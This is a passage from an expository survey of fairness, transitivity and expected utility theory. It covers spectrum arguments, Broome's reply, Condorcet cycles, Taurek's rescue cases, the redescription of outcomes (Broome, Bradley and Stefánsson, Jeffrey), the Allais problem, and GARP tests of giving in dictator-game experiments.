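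Fudenberg and Levine also construct transitive preferences that drop the condition and include both kinds of fairness, using a weighted average of ex ante and ex post scores like Saito's. Without the condition, Ann's attitude to her own risks depends on what Ben will get and when, so she has to consider this even before accepting a gamble that affects only her own money. This is awkward for an economist who wants to measure her risk aversion, but it is hardly a defect in someone who cares about Ben.

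### From agony to a hangnail

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argue that "better than" may not be transitive. If they are right, an altruist who always prefers the better outcome will sometimes have cyclic preferences.

Their main argument uses a spectrum, a long series of outcomes in which each differs only a little in quality from the one before. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, sets out Rachels's version. Suppose Ann must choose one of 26 lives for Ben, which are equally long and differ only in the pain he suffers. In life A, he suffers excruciating agony for a year. In life B, the pain is slightly less intense but lasts two years. Each later life makes the pain slightly milder again and doubles its duration, until in life Z he has a mild pain, such as a hangnail, for 2²⁵ (about 34 million) years.

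1. A seems better than B, because the pain in B is almost as bad and lasts twice as long. For the same reason B seems better than C, and so on down to Z.
2. If "better than" is transitive, A is better than Z.
3. To many people, however, Z seems better than A, because they would choose any amount of mild discomfort over a year of torture.

Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Persson*, explains these judgements by two principles. People add up the suffering when they compare neighbours in the series, so they judge a longer pain of nearly the same intensity to be worse. They don't add it up when they compare the two ends, because no number of mosquito bites is as bad as torture. Each principle is plausible within its own range, but relying on both produces a cycle.

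According to Temkin, most people who make these judgements implicitly rely on an "essentially comparative" view of value, on which the factors that matter in assessing an outcome, and how much they matter, can depend on the alternative it is compared with. He contrasts this with an "internal aspects" view, on which an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features and corresponds to a number, or a range of numbers, on a line. The internal aspects view guarantees transitivity because the ordering of numbers is transitive.

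The same conflict arises when the suffering falls on different people. A review of Temkin's 2012 book *Rethinking the Good* reports that he judges it worse for fifty people to have a severe psychosis than for practically any number to catch a slight cold. A series of gradually milder illnesses, each affecting many more people, could connect the two. The reviewer adds that Temkin claims only that we might have to reject transitivity.

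In *Sources of Transitivity*, Muñoz works through a version with 100 populations. The first has 10¹¹ people, with a quality of life of 100. Each later population is ten times larger than the one before, with a quality of life one point lower, so the last has 10¹¹⁰ people with a quality of life of 1. Each population after the first seems better than the one before it, yet the first seems better than the last.

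Muñoz argues that this cycle can arise without Temkin's shifting values. Each population has a fixed score in two parts, its average well-being and its total. If two populations' averages differ by less than 99 points, the one with the higher total wins. Otherwise, the one with the higher average wins. Population 100 then beats population 50, and population 50 beats population 1, both on total well-being, but population 1 beats population 100 on average well-being. The scores never change, but the cycle arises because the rule compares totals for some pairs and averages for others. Ranking the populations by any single number would remove the cycle.

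Concern for particular people can produce a much shorter cycle. Many people think morality is about making people happy, not about creating more happy people. Muñoz considers a principle of this kind, under which one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for no one, and an outcome cannot be better or worse for a person who would not exist in the alternative. The numbers give each person's well-being, and a dash means the person never exists.

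| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | – |
| Betty | – | 20 | 5 |
| Chico | 5 | – | 20 |

Only Alan exists in both A and B, and he does better in A, so A is better than B. Only Betty exists in both B and C, and she does better in B, so B is better than C. Only Chico exists in both C and A, and he does better in C, so C is better than A.

This cycle involves no vast numbers, so a failure to imagine 34 million years of discomfort cannot explain it. But the principle is doubtful because, when it ranks A above B, it gives no weight to Betty's excellent life in B or to Chico's in A. Someone who likes the idea behind it could apply it only to outcomes in which the same people exist. The principle would then not rank A, B and C, and the cycle would disappear.

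### Broome's reply

In 2004 the philosopher John Broome replied that transitivity is a logical truth about comparatives. "Better than" is the comparative of "good", just as "taller than" is the comparative of "tall". If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Chico, Ann must be taller than Chico. On Broome's view "better than" works the same way, so anyone who claims to have found a cycle has misjudged at least one pair.

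Some relations do run in circles. Muñoz quotes Temkin's example of three dice:

- Die A has the faces 6, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2.
- Die B has the faces 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2.
- Die C has the faces 6, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3.

Die A is more likely to beat die B than to lose to it, B is more likely to beat C, and C is more likely to beat A. But "is likely to beat" is not the comparative of any adjective, and there is no quality that each die has more of than the next. The example therefore doesn't refute Broome's claim that comparatives are transitive.

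According to Nebel, Temkin answers that "better than" has one sense that is transitive by logic or language, and another that refers to an important normative relation and need not be transitive. If so, Broome is right about the first sense, but the reasons for choosing one outcome over another may still form a cycle.

Nebel gives an argument that doesn't assume transitivity. It uses what he calls the badness principle, which says that anything worse than something bad is also bad. Suppose each of Ben's 26 lives also contains three years of ecstasy, just enough to make life A neither good nor bad overall. Life D, with eight years of severe pain, is surely bad. If each life is worse than the one before it, then E is bad, and so is every life down to Z. But if A is worse than Z, then A must also be bad, which contradicts the assumption that it is neutral.

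Someone who accepts the cycle could reject the badness principle or deny that anything is good or bad. Nebel finds both options less plausible than giving up one of the judgements that produced the cycle. He also argues that Temkin's own account of the normative relation implies the principle, so switching to another sense of "better than" does not avoid the problem. This is a stronger objection to Temkin than Broome's reply, because the badness principle is hard to deny even for someone willing to doubt transitivity.

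*Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* reports an objection by Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve, who compare the argument against transitivity to Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. Rachels and Temkin claim that it is always better to have a given pain than one a little less intense that lasts much longer. But repeated small reductions may never lead to a mild pain. Intensities of 100, 75, 62.5 and so on, with each reduction half the size of the last, never fall below 50. The objection exposes a gap in the general argument, but steps of a fixed size close it. Muñoz's populations, for instance, go from 100 to 1 in 99 equal steps.

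*Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample* offers a psychological explanation. People often simplify a choice by ignoring a feature on which the options are similar and deciding by one on which they differ. Neighbouring lives in the series have pains of similar intensity, so people decide by duration. The difference in intensity between the first and last lives is too large to ignore. If this is how the judgements arise, each comparison of neighbours leaves out a small gain in comfort, and 25 such gains add up to the difference between torture and a hangnail. This gives good reason to distrust the comparisons between neighbours, though it doesn't show which of them is false.

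Nebel tentatively treats spectrum arguments as instances of the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else. Temkin rejects the comparison. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that some populations in the series are only "almost better" than their predecessors, a relation that can form cycles even though "better" cannot. Theron Pummer argues that there is strong reason, apart from transitivity, to reject the combination of claims that spectrum arguments depend on.

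Broome's reply also doesn't show that preferences must be transitive, as the VNM axioms require. It concerns which outcomes are better, and "prefers" is not a comparative adjective. If Broome is right, Ann's circular preferences don't match the facts about which outcomes are better, but they are still logically possible. Whether they are irrational is a separate question, which economists usually try to answer with the money pump, a series of trades that would leave her poorer.

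### Counting heads

Ann's preferences might also form a cycle if she weighs people's interests by majority. Suppose she is buying one kind of fruit for three friends and cares only about giving them what they want. In this example from Muñoz, the numbers measure how much each friend would enjoy each fruit.

| | Apples | Bananas | Cherries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Betty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
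| Chico | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 7 | 3 |

Each friend has a transitive ranking, but if Ann prefers whatever most of them prefer, her own ranking is cyclic. Alan and Chico prefer apples to bananas, Alan and Betty prefer bananas to cherries, and Betty and Chico prefer cherries to apples. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory, but here it arises within one person's preferences. It can arise only if Ann is choosing for at least three people. If she were choosing for two, a majority would mean both of them, and the preferences they share would be transitive because each person's ranking is.

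Ann's preferences do form a cycle, but majority rule is a poor way to weigh interests because it ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. Ann prefers cherries to apples even though Alan would gain 10 from apples and Betty and Chico would each lose only 1. She would still prefer cherries if Alan's gain were a million times as large. If she added up everyone's numbers instead, she would rank apples first, bananas second and cherries third, with no cycle.

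Someone could defend majority rule by denying that we can compare one person's enjoyment with another's. If the numbers for Alan and Betty are on different scales, their sum is meaningless, and Ann can use only each friend's ranking. But as Simon and colleagues pointed out, an altruist can make such comparisons within her own preferences.

Even if Ann uses only her friends' rankings, she could avoid a cycle by comparing the fruits' average places. Each fruit comes first for one friend, second for another and third for the last, so she would be indifferent between all three. Her preferences would be transitive on each menu, but they could change when the menu does. If the shop runs out of cherries, apples come first for Alan and Chico and second for Betty, so Ann would now prefer apples to bananas.

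### The last apple

Amartya Sen's well-known example of menu-dependent choice is a dinner guest who sees one apple left in the fruit basket. He would like it but takes nothing, because he doesn't want to deprive anyone else. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. His choice between that apple and nothing therefore depends on whether a second apple is available.

The guest breaks a consistency condition that Sen calls property α. Under this condition, someone who is willing to choose an option from a large menu must still be willing to choose it from any smaller menu that includes it. The guest would take the first apple when there are two in the basket, but not when it is the only one left. He doesn't break transitivity. With one apple in the basket he prefers taking nothing to taking the apple, with two he prefers taking either apple to taking nothing, and neither ranking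 contains a cycle.

One of the two kinds of inconsistency can occur without the other. Offered two slices of cake at a time, someone too polite to take the largest might choose small over medium, medium over large, and small over large. These choices fit a transitive ranking, with small first and large last, but the same person might take the medium slice when offered all three.

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, explains that preferences may depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. A guest who objects to taking the last apple might happily eat it if his host put it on his plate. One way to restore consistency is to describe the outcomes more finely, so that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different outcomes.

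The guest's politeness also bears on Temkin's explanation of spectrum cases, because the value of an option can depend on the alternatives without creating a cycle, as long as each menu has its own transitive ranking. Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that essentially comparative value gives very limited support to intransitivity. He thinks the better conclusion is that some outcomes are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

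### When neither claim is stronger

If Ann cannot rank two people's claims, her preferences are incomplete, which is easy to mistake for intransitivity. Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, discusses a case based on the work of the philosopher John Taurek, who argued in 1977 that the number of people saved should not count. Ann has one dose of a drug. Aaron and Alex each need half of it to survive, and Betty needs all of it. Ann can save Aaron alone and waste the other half, save Aaron and Alex, or save Betty.

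On Taurek's view, saving Aaron alone is neither better nor worse than saving Betty. Saving both Aaron and Alex is better than saving Aaron alone, since it is better for Alex and worse for nobody. But on Taurek's view, saving both is still neither better nor worse than saving Betty.

Whether this breaks transitivity depends on what "neither better nor worse" means. Muñoz takes it to mean "equally good". Saving Aaron alone is then at least as good as saving Betty, and saving Betty is at least as good as saving Aaron and Alex, but saving Aaron alone is not at least as good as saving Aaron and Alex. This violates transitivity, though strict preferences never form a cycle. If Ann instead does not rank saving Betty relative to the other options, completeness fails and transitivity survives. On either reading, she can save Aaron and Alex, or save Betty, without preferring another option.

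Small improvements provide a test for indifference. If the mother were exactly indifferent between giving the treat to Abby and giving it to Sam, making Abby's treat slightly larger would lead her to prefer giving it to Abby. If she still had no preference, she was not indifferent in the sense the VNM theorem requires. Muñoz notes that the same thing happens with coffee and tea. A person may prefer neither drink, and still prefer neither after the coffee reaches a slightly nicer temperature.

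Weyma Lübbe and others have tried to make Taurek's view transitive. When Ann could have saved both Aaron and Alex, they rank saving only Aaron below saving Betty, because saving only Aaron lets Alex die for nothing. Muñoz answers with a case in which Aaron, Alex and Alice each need a third of the drug, while Betty and Boris each need half. Saving Aaron alone, saving Aaron and Alex, and saving Betty alone would all let someone die for nothing, so this fault no longer distinguishes the three options and the original pattern returns.

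Taurek's view is extreme because of the size of the improvement it ignores. Even if Ann could save a hundred people instead of Betty, he would not call saving the hundred better. Muñoz describes a moderate version on which saving more people is better if the difference in numbers is large enough. An option can then be better only if it saves more people, so this version can't produce a cycle either.

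Taurek's view also breaks a different consistency condition from the one the dinner guest's politeness breaks. It satisfies property α, since removing options never makes a permissible rescue wrong. But it breaks what Sen calls property β, which requires that if two options are both permissible, adding a third doesn't make only one of them wrong. When Ann can save only Aaron or Betty, either choice is permissible. Once she can also save Aaron and Alex together, saving Aaron alone becomes wrong, while saving Betty remains permissible.

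People with incomplete preferences can make choices that look cyclic. Sen observes that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. Suppose that, on different days, Ann saves Aaron instead of Betty, Betty instead of Aaron and Alex, and Aaron and Alex instead of Aaron alone. An observer who treats each choice as a strict preference will conclude that her preferences are cyclic, but her only strict preference is for saving Aaron and Alex over saving Aaron alone. A laboratory test that forces people to pick an option can lead to the same mistake unless it also lets them say that they have no preference.

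## The case that expected utility can absorb fairness

Defenders of expected utility can accept the mother's reason for tossing a coin and still deny that she violates independence. They can object that the argument against her describes the outcomes too coarsely. If the only outcomes are "Abby gets the treat" and "Sam gets the treat", then Abby winning the treat in a fair draw counts as the same outcome as Abby getting it because her mother chose her. If the mother cares about how she treats her children, these are different outcomes, and she can value them differently.

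John Broome gave the best-known version of this reply in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, compare it with the distinction between getting something honestly and getting it dishonestly. Someone who would rather earn $100 than steal it isn't inconsistent, even though she ends up with $100 either way.

### Two ways to get a treat

Suppose the mother assigns a utility of 7 to either child getting the treat after a fair draw, and 5 to either child getting it by decree.

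| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | Abby gets it after a fair draw (7) | Sam gets it after a fair draw (7) | 7 |
| Choose Abby | Abby gets it by decree (5) | Abby gets it by decree (5) | 5 |
| Choose Sam | Sam gets it by decree (5) | Sam gets it by decree (5) | 5 |

These outcomes are re-described to include how they came about. The mother maximises expected utility by tossing the coin. She is still indifferent between the two decrees, but the toss is no longer a mixture of them, so independence doesn't imply that the toss is only as good as a decree.

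If a missing bite lowers her utility by 0.5, tossing for the bitten treat gives her 6.5 however the coin lands, so she no longer violates dominance. With these numbers, she also won't toss if doing so spoils the treat enough to lower her utility by more than 2.

Dropping independence would not by itself remove the need to re-describe the outcomes. Rank-dependent utility theory, a version of which the philosopher Lara Buchak defends, drops independence and lets people give extra weight to the worse results of a gamble, but it keeps dominance. Bradley and Stefánsson show that a mother who ranks her options this way still can't prefer the toss, unless the value of an outcome depends on the chances that led to it.

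Distinguishing only between fair draws and decrees is too crude, however. A draw that gives Abby an 80 per cent chance is less fair than an even one, but fairer than a decree, because Sam still has a 20 per cent chance. The mother could describe each outcome by the chance p that Abby had, and give it the utility 5 + 8p(1 − p). An even draw then scores 7, an 80–20 draw 6.28 and a decree 5.

### Re-describing a cycle

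Redescribing the outcomes can also remove a cycle. When Ann follows the majority of her three friends, she prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. But choosing apples over bananas overrules only Betty, while choosing apples over cherries overrules both Betty and Chico. If Ann cares about how many friends she overrules, "apples instead of bananas" and "apples instead of cherries" are different outcomes.

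The three pairs of fruit now give six outcomes. Ann can assign −1 to each outcome that overrules one friend and −2 to each that overrules two. She makes the same three choices as before, but her ranking of the six outcomes is transitive. The same approach works for the spectrum arguments if having a hangnail for 34 million years instead of a year of agony counts as a different outcome from having the same hangnail instead of a slightly worse pain.

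Ann's preferences are now consistent, but they give her less guidance. Transitivity ordinarily lets her work out a third preference from two others, but no two of her preferences share an outcome any more. If the shop has all three fruits, buying apples is another new outcome, "apples instead of bananas or cherries", and her choices between pairs don't settle how she should rank it. Completeness also requires her to compare "apples instead of bananas" with "apples instead of cherries", although no shop could offer her that choice.

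### Lotteries that could not happen

The mother faces a more serious version of this problem. The VNM theorem assumes that she can rank every lottery over her list of outcomes, and one of these lotteries gives "Abby gets the treat after a fair draw" with probability 1. If Abby is certain to get the treat, there was no fair draw. Yet a VNM utility comes from comparing a gamble with an outcome received for certain, so the number 7 rests on a comparison with something that could never happen.

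A rigged draw that everyone else believes to be fair would not solve the problem. Abby would be certain to win, but the mother would know the draw was rigged, so she would be choosing a different outcome.

Another lottery on the list gives "Abby gets it by decree" and "Sam gets it by decree" an even chance each. Both outcomes are worth 5, so its expected utility is 5. But to bring it about, the mother would have to use something like a coin toss to choose which decree to issue, and she values an even draw at 7. A defender of expected utility has to say that the outcomes of this lottery are misdescribed.

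The problem is worse if the descriptions include exact chances. The outcome "Abby gets the treat after having an 80 per cent chance" can occur only in a lottery that gives her that chance. No two possible lotteries therefore share an outcome, and mixing two of them produces a lottery whose outcome descriptions misstate Abby's chance. Independence is a condition on mixtures, so it no longer constrains how the mother ranks the lotteries she could face.

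Broome used the statistician Leonard Savage's version of expected utility, in which an option assigns an outcome to each state of the world, such as heads or tails. Savage's theory requires the agent to rank every possible assignment, including one on which Abby gets the treat "after a fair draw" whether the coin lands heads or tails. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) report in *Counterfactual Desirability* that Broome noted the tension between his proposal and this requirement, which he called the rectangular field assumption.

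A defender could ask the mother to imagine the impossible lotteries and rank them, but she could never act on her rankings, and it is hard to see what would make them right or wrong. The defender could instead drop those lotteries and keep the formula. The theorem would then no longer guarantee that the mother's preferences fix the utilities up to a choice of scale. Utilities of 7 and 5 fit her choice between the toss and the decrees, but so do 100 and 5.

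### Desirability and what might have happened

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory that avoids the impossible lotteries. Its objects of preference are propositions, and it leaves out any proposition that can't be true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if the proposition were true. For the mother,

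Des(toss) = ½ Des(toss, and Abby gets the treat) + ½ Des(toss, and Sam gets the treat).

"Toss, and Abby gets the treat" and "Abby gets the treat" need not be equally desirable. Jeffrey's theory replaces independence with a weaker condition called averaging. If two propositions can't both be true, then "one or the other is true" must rank no higher than the better of them and no lower than the worse. The mother satisfies this condition because she ranks the toss equally with its two possible results. Broome later tested Harsanyi's theorem in this kind of theory because several existing proofs relied implicitly on strong assumptions.

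Bradley and Stefánsson think that simply labelling an outcome "fair" leaves too much unexplained. A theory should also say what it is about the toss that makes the outcome fair. They therefore add counterfactuals, which are propositions about what would have happened under other conditions. Suppose the coin lands heads and Abby gets the treat. The mother compares two possibilities:

- Abby gets the treat, and Sam would have got it on tails.
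- Abby gets the treat, and she would have got it on tails too.

The mother prefers the first possibility, although in both the coin lands the same way and the same child gets the treat. Formally, each possibility pairs the actual world with the world that would have been actual if the coin had landed the other way. The mother can assign a desirability to each pair. In *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism*, Stefánsson (2015) uses the name "modal consequentialism" for the view that the value of what happens often depends on what could have happened.

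This account explains where the extra 2 units of utility come from, but not why unrealised possibilities should matter morally. Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge this limitation.

Bradley and Stefánsson's account also doesn't reconcile the mother's preferences with expected utility as they define it. They argue that expected utility requires two separate conditions: separability, which means that the value of what would happen on heads doesn't depend on what would happen on tails, and ethical actualism, which means that only what actually happens matters. The mother rejects ethical actualism, so she maximises Jeffrey's desirability but not expected utility. They conclude that rationality doesn't require people to maximise expected utility.

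Bradley and Stefánsson also argue that expected utility puts implausible constraints on people's beliefs. Suppose a prize is in exactly one of two boxes. If Ann learns that she would win by opening the left box, she can infer that she would lose by opening the right one. Expected utility, as they formulate it, requires these two conditional facts to be independent of each other. A defender could reply that the theory should apply only to outcomes that specify everything Ann cares about. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that this narrows the scope of their result without making the constraint more plausible.

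A defender of expected utility can still include the moral effect of the counterfactual in the description of what actually happened. "Sam lost, but his mother treated him fairly" is a fact about the actual world. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that a sufficiently detailed description could satisfy ethical actualism, but they deny that it would also secure separability, because facts about one possibility can still be evidence about another.

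In their 2023 paper, they apply their earlier theory of chance-sensitive utility to the fairness of lotteries. In this theory, the value of an outcome can depend on the lottery that produced it. A lottery P is worth

P₁V(z₁, P) + P₂V(z₂, P) + … ,

where each z is an outcome, each numbered P is its probability, and V gives the value of getting that outcome from that lottery. The mother's formula, 5 + 8p(1 − p), is one example. They suggest that a chance is itself a good, and that each further increase in someone's chance is worth less to him. Half a chance of the treat is then worth more than half as much as the treat, so two half chances are together worth more than giving one child the treat outright. On their view, Sam's chance is good for him even if he doesn't care about having it.

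The same assumption can explain why people prefer gambles with known probabilities to gambles with unknown ones, so Bradley and Stefánsson did not invent it just to justify coin tosses. But it can favour an unequal draw if one child benefits more from chances than the other. Bradley and Stefánsson admit that the theory may be too permissive without further constraints.

### If any difference can split an outcome

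A mother might like to give Abby exactly a 37 per cent chance of the treat. She would assign a utility of 9 to either child getting it after a draw with those odds, and 1 to every other outcome. Chance-sensitive utility can represent her preferences as easily as it represents a concern for fairness. If she prefers to hold a fair draw on Tuesdays and to choose the child herself on Wednesdays, she can also include the day of the week in the description of each outcome.

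The emptiness objection is that if any difference can split one outcome into two, no choice could ever break an axiom. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who objected in 1968 that "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that unlimited re-description would leave the theory unable to predict or guide choices.

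In the fruit example, Ann had a reason to distinguish "apples instead of bananas" from "apples instead of cherries". But someone whose preferences were cyclic through carelessness could use the same labels without any reason, and her preferences would become transitive too. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* examines attempts to save transitivity in this way and discusses Broome's warning that they can make the requirement vacuous.

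Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as distinct only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Otherwise, rationality requires indifference between them. The mother can't appeal to the day of the week, because a treat on Tuesday is no fairer than the same treat on Wednesday. Nor is there any obvious reason to favour a 37 per cent chance over a 38 per cent one. But she can appeal to the fair draw, if it gives Sam something he was owed.

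On Broome's account, when a good can't go to everyone with a claim to it, a lottery gives each claim what Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, calls "surrogate satisfaction". Broome thinks this can outweigh some unfairness in the final result. Suppose Sam has a slightly stronger claim to the treat than Abby. The mother might still toss a coin, because the toss gives some weight to both claims. Lazenby objects that a lottery's contribution to fairness should count only when the options are equally fair in outcome, so the mother should give the treat to Sam. If fairness in outcome comes in fine degrees, this strict priority for fair outcomes could violate continuity, as Ann's absolute priority for Ben's life did.

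Applying Broome's rule therefore requires a moral judgement. The rule might allow Ann to treat getting apples by overruling one friend as a different outcome from getting them by overruling two, but only if overruling people matters in itself. The spectrum cases are harder, because the hangnail is no less painful for Ben when the alternative was agony. Anyone who wants to count the hangnail as a different outcome when the alternative changes has to explain why the alternative affects the value of Ben's life.

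Broome uses the emptiness objection to attack moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. As Mamou explains, Broome argues that even transitivity doesn't constrain preferences unless some further principle of rationality restricts them. *Decision Theory* described decision theory as setting aside the question of which desires are appropriate. If Broome is right, decision theory can't set that question aside and still have axioms that anyone could violate.

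*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defends the Humean view. Standard decision theory assumes that the description of a choice includes everything relevant to the person choosing. On this view, the axioms apply only once we know what she cares about, but her preferences can still turn out to be inconsistent. The mother who loves Tuesdays is consistent if the day really matters to her, though her preference may be strange.

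James Dreier raised a different problem for Broome's rule in 1996. A person may have a justification for an act but do it for another reason. Suppose a mother tosses the coin because she wrongly believes that it gives each child a better than even chance. Fairness could justify the toss, but it played no part in her thinking, and re-describing the outcomes as fair would hide her mistake. This suggests treating two outcomes as different only when the person choosing prefers one to the other.

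Baccelli and Mongin find that rule the most defensible of those proposed, though hard to apply. The mother can probably say whether she cares about the draw, but in more complicated gambles people may not distinguish outcomes as a theorist does, or even understand the theorist's distinctions. Going by actual preferences also allows the love of Tuesdays to count again, so this rule answers Dreier's objection better than it answers the objection from emptiness.

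Another option is to keep the expected utility formula and restrict the utility functions that people can have. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz favours this approach, and notes that a 2015 paper by Richard Pettigrew recasts Buchak's theory in this form. For the mother, the restriction might be that, other things being equal, a draw with more equal chances is never worse. Her original formula satisfies this condition, but the taste for 37 per cent violates it. Finding a mother who prefers 80–20 draws to even ones would then refute the theory.

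### What a formal theory of fairness has to give up

Baccelli and Mongin also object that re-description usually saves an axiom by making it irrelevant to the case, and none of these restrictions addresses that objection. The mother's preference for the toss is compatible with independence, but the axiom does not explain it. They would prefer a worked-out theory that keeps the axiom and implies the troublesome preference. *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli 2020) also discusses the strategy as it appears in Bradley's work.

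They test it on a famous problem that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The prizes are in millions of francs.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 100 for certain | 10% chance of 500, 89% chance of 100, 1% chance of 0 |
| Second choice | 11% chance of 100, otherwise 0 | 10% chance of 500, otherwise 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safer option first and the riskier one second, which violates independence. A natural way to re-describe the outcomes is to treat getting nothing as more disappointing in the first choice, where a large prize was almost certain. In David Bell's theory, disappointment depends on how far a result falls short of the gamble's average. The riskier option averages 139 in the first choice and 50 in the second, so getting nothing is more disappointing in the first. Baccelli and Mongin show that a simple version of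 this theory reproduces Allais's choices. But it does so by violating Savage's counterpart of independence, because the value of a result depends on what else the gamble could have produced.

Regret instead depends on how a result compares with what the rejected option would have given in the same circumstances. Most theories of regret keep Savage's principle, so they can't reproduce the choices.

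Fairness has the same structure as disappointment, because how fairly the mother treated Sam depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. Saito's formula develops this idea into a theory that violates independence over allocations. Re-description can hide the violation by changing what counts as an outcome, but it can't produce a theory that both favours the toss and satisfies independence over who gets the treat.

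### An apparent exception in games

Ismail and Peeters (2023), in *Social preferences and expected utility*, claim that a concern for equal chances is compatible with expected utility in games, under one condition. They compare a game between two people with a decision problem in which one of them faces the same choices and the same payoffs for herself, but plays against chance. Call the players Ann and Ben. Ann's game utility is how much she values an option when Ben is there, and her selfish utility is how much she values it when he isn't. The difference between them is her social utility:

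social utility = game utility − selfish utility.

In one example, Ann chooses Left or Right while Ben picks between his two moves at random. Left gives Ann an expected $5 and Ben an expected $10, and Right gives them $15 and $10. If Ann also decides by tossing a coin, each expects $10. Ann loses one unit of social utility whenever their expected payoffs are unequal.

| Ann's choice | Selfish utility | Social utility | Game utility |
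|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Right | 15 | −1 | 14 |
| Toss between them | 9 | 0 | 9 |

In the game, the toss is worth 9, halfway between 4 and 14, as expected utility requires. This works only because Ann's selfish utility for the toss is 9 rather than 10, the average of 5 and 15. When she plays alone, her dislike of randomising lowers the toss's utility by one unit, which cancels out her social taste for randomising.

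They prove a general version of this condition. If Ann's game utility obeys expected utility, her selfish utility does too if and only if her social utility for any randomised choice is the average of its values for the possible results. A dislike of unequal expected payoffs violates this condition. Left and Right each have a social utility of −1, so a toss between them would also need a social utility of −1, but it has 0. Ann therefore cannot be averse to ex ante inequality if she obeys expected utility both with Ben and alone.

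This leaves Fudenberg and Levine's theorems intact. Fudenberg and Levine define ex ante fairness by the choices Ann makes when those choices affect Ben, and in the game her choices satisfy independence. She prefers Right to the toss and the toss to Left, as she would if she did not care about equal chances. Her concern appears only when we subtract one set of utilities from the other, and she violates independence when she plays alone.

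The condition is also hard to believe. Someone might dislike leaving her own affairs to chance, but there is no reason for this dislike to exactly match her concern for Ben in every game. The condition wouldn't help the mother either, because her strict preference for the toss violates independence when her children are involved.

### The price of keeping the axioms

Re-description gives defenders of expected utility a reasonable answer to the charge that the mother is inconsistent. She can calculate how much of the treat to give up for a fair draw, and she never chooses an option that is certain to be worse by her own standards. Defenders also don't have to call a common moral concern irrational. But they must either accept rankings of impossible lotteries or move to a theory like Jeffrey's, which has no independence axiom.

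They also can no longer predict her choice from the axioms and her attitude to the two children alone. Suppose two economists know that she doesn't mind which child gets the treat. One thinks that a fair draw changes the outcome, and expects her to toss a coin even if a bite of the treat is lost by doing so. The other thinks that only the treat matters, and expects her to give the whole treat to one child without tossing. If she tosses the coin, the second economist can either say that she has violated independence or add fairness to the description of the outcome. The axiom doesn't settle which to do, because it applies only after someone has decided which differences between outcomes matter.

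## What experiments on giving show about transitivity

Economists who test transitivity in the laboratory must also decide what counts as an outcome. In experiments on giving, they usually define an outcome as the amount of money each person gets, and test whether someone's choices fit a single transitive ranking of those allocations. Most of these experiments use the dictator game, in which one person alone decides how to divide money between herself and others.

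### Changing the price of giving

A single division of $10 can't reveal an inconsistency, because Ann might have any number of reasons for giving Ben $3. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, therefore varied the price of giving. Their subjects divided tokens that were worth different numbers of points to the two people. Suppose Ann has 40 tokens to divide under each of these budgets:

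| | Value of a token Ann keeps | Value of a token she passes | Ann passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving is expensive | 3 | 1 | 35 tokens | (15, 35) |
| Giving is cheap | 1 | 3 | 5 tokens | (35, 15) |

When giving was expensive, Ann could have had (75, 15), which is better for her than (35, 15) and no worse for Ben. She chose (15, 35) instead, so she seems to prefer (15, 35) to (35, 15). When giving was cheap, she could have had (15, 75), which is better for Ben than (15, 35) and no worse for her. She chose (35, 15) instead, so she seems to prefer (35, 15) to (15, 35). No transitive ranking can produce both choices if more money for either person is always an improvement.

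The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) extends this test to chains of choices. Ann directly reveals a preference for X over Y if she chooses X when she could have afforded Y. She indirectly reveals one if a chain of direct preferences leads from X to Y. If she reveals a preference for X over Y in either way, GARP requires that she never choose Y from a budget that would have covered X with money left over. With linear budgets like these, a set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function, which rises with both people's money, could have produced it.

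The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the violations are. It is the largest fraction to which one could shrink every budget and leave no violations. In the example, each of Ann's choices would have cost only two-thirds of the other budget, so her index is 0.67. The index is 1 for someone with no violations, and also for someone whose violations would disappear if she moved a choice by a tiny amount. Andreoni and Miller admit that the index has no natural cut-off, and follow the economist Hal Varian in using 0.95.

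### How consistent givers are

Andreoni and Miller tested 176 economics students. Those in the first four sessions faced 8 budgets and those in the fifth faced 11. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters carried out one randomly chosen decision per student. When a token was worth the same to both people, the students gave away 23 per cent on average, about the same as in earlier dictator games.

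Only 18 students violated GARP or either of two related axioms. For 14 of them, a tiny change in their choices would have removed every violation of GARP. Three had an index below 0.95, and the lowest was 0.83.

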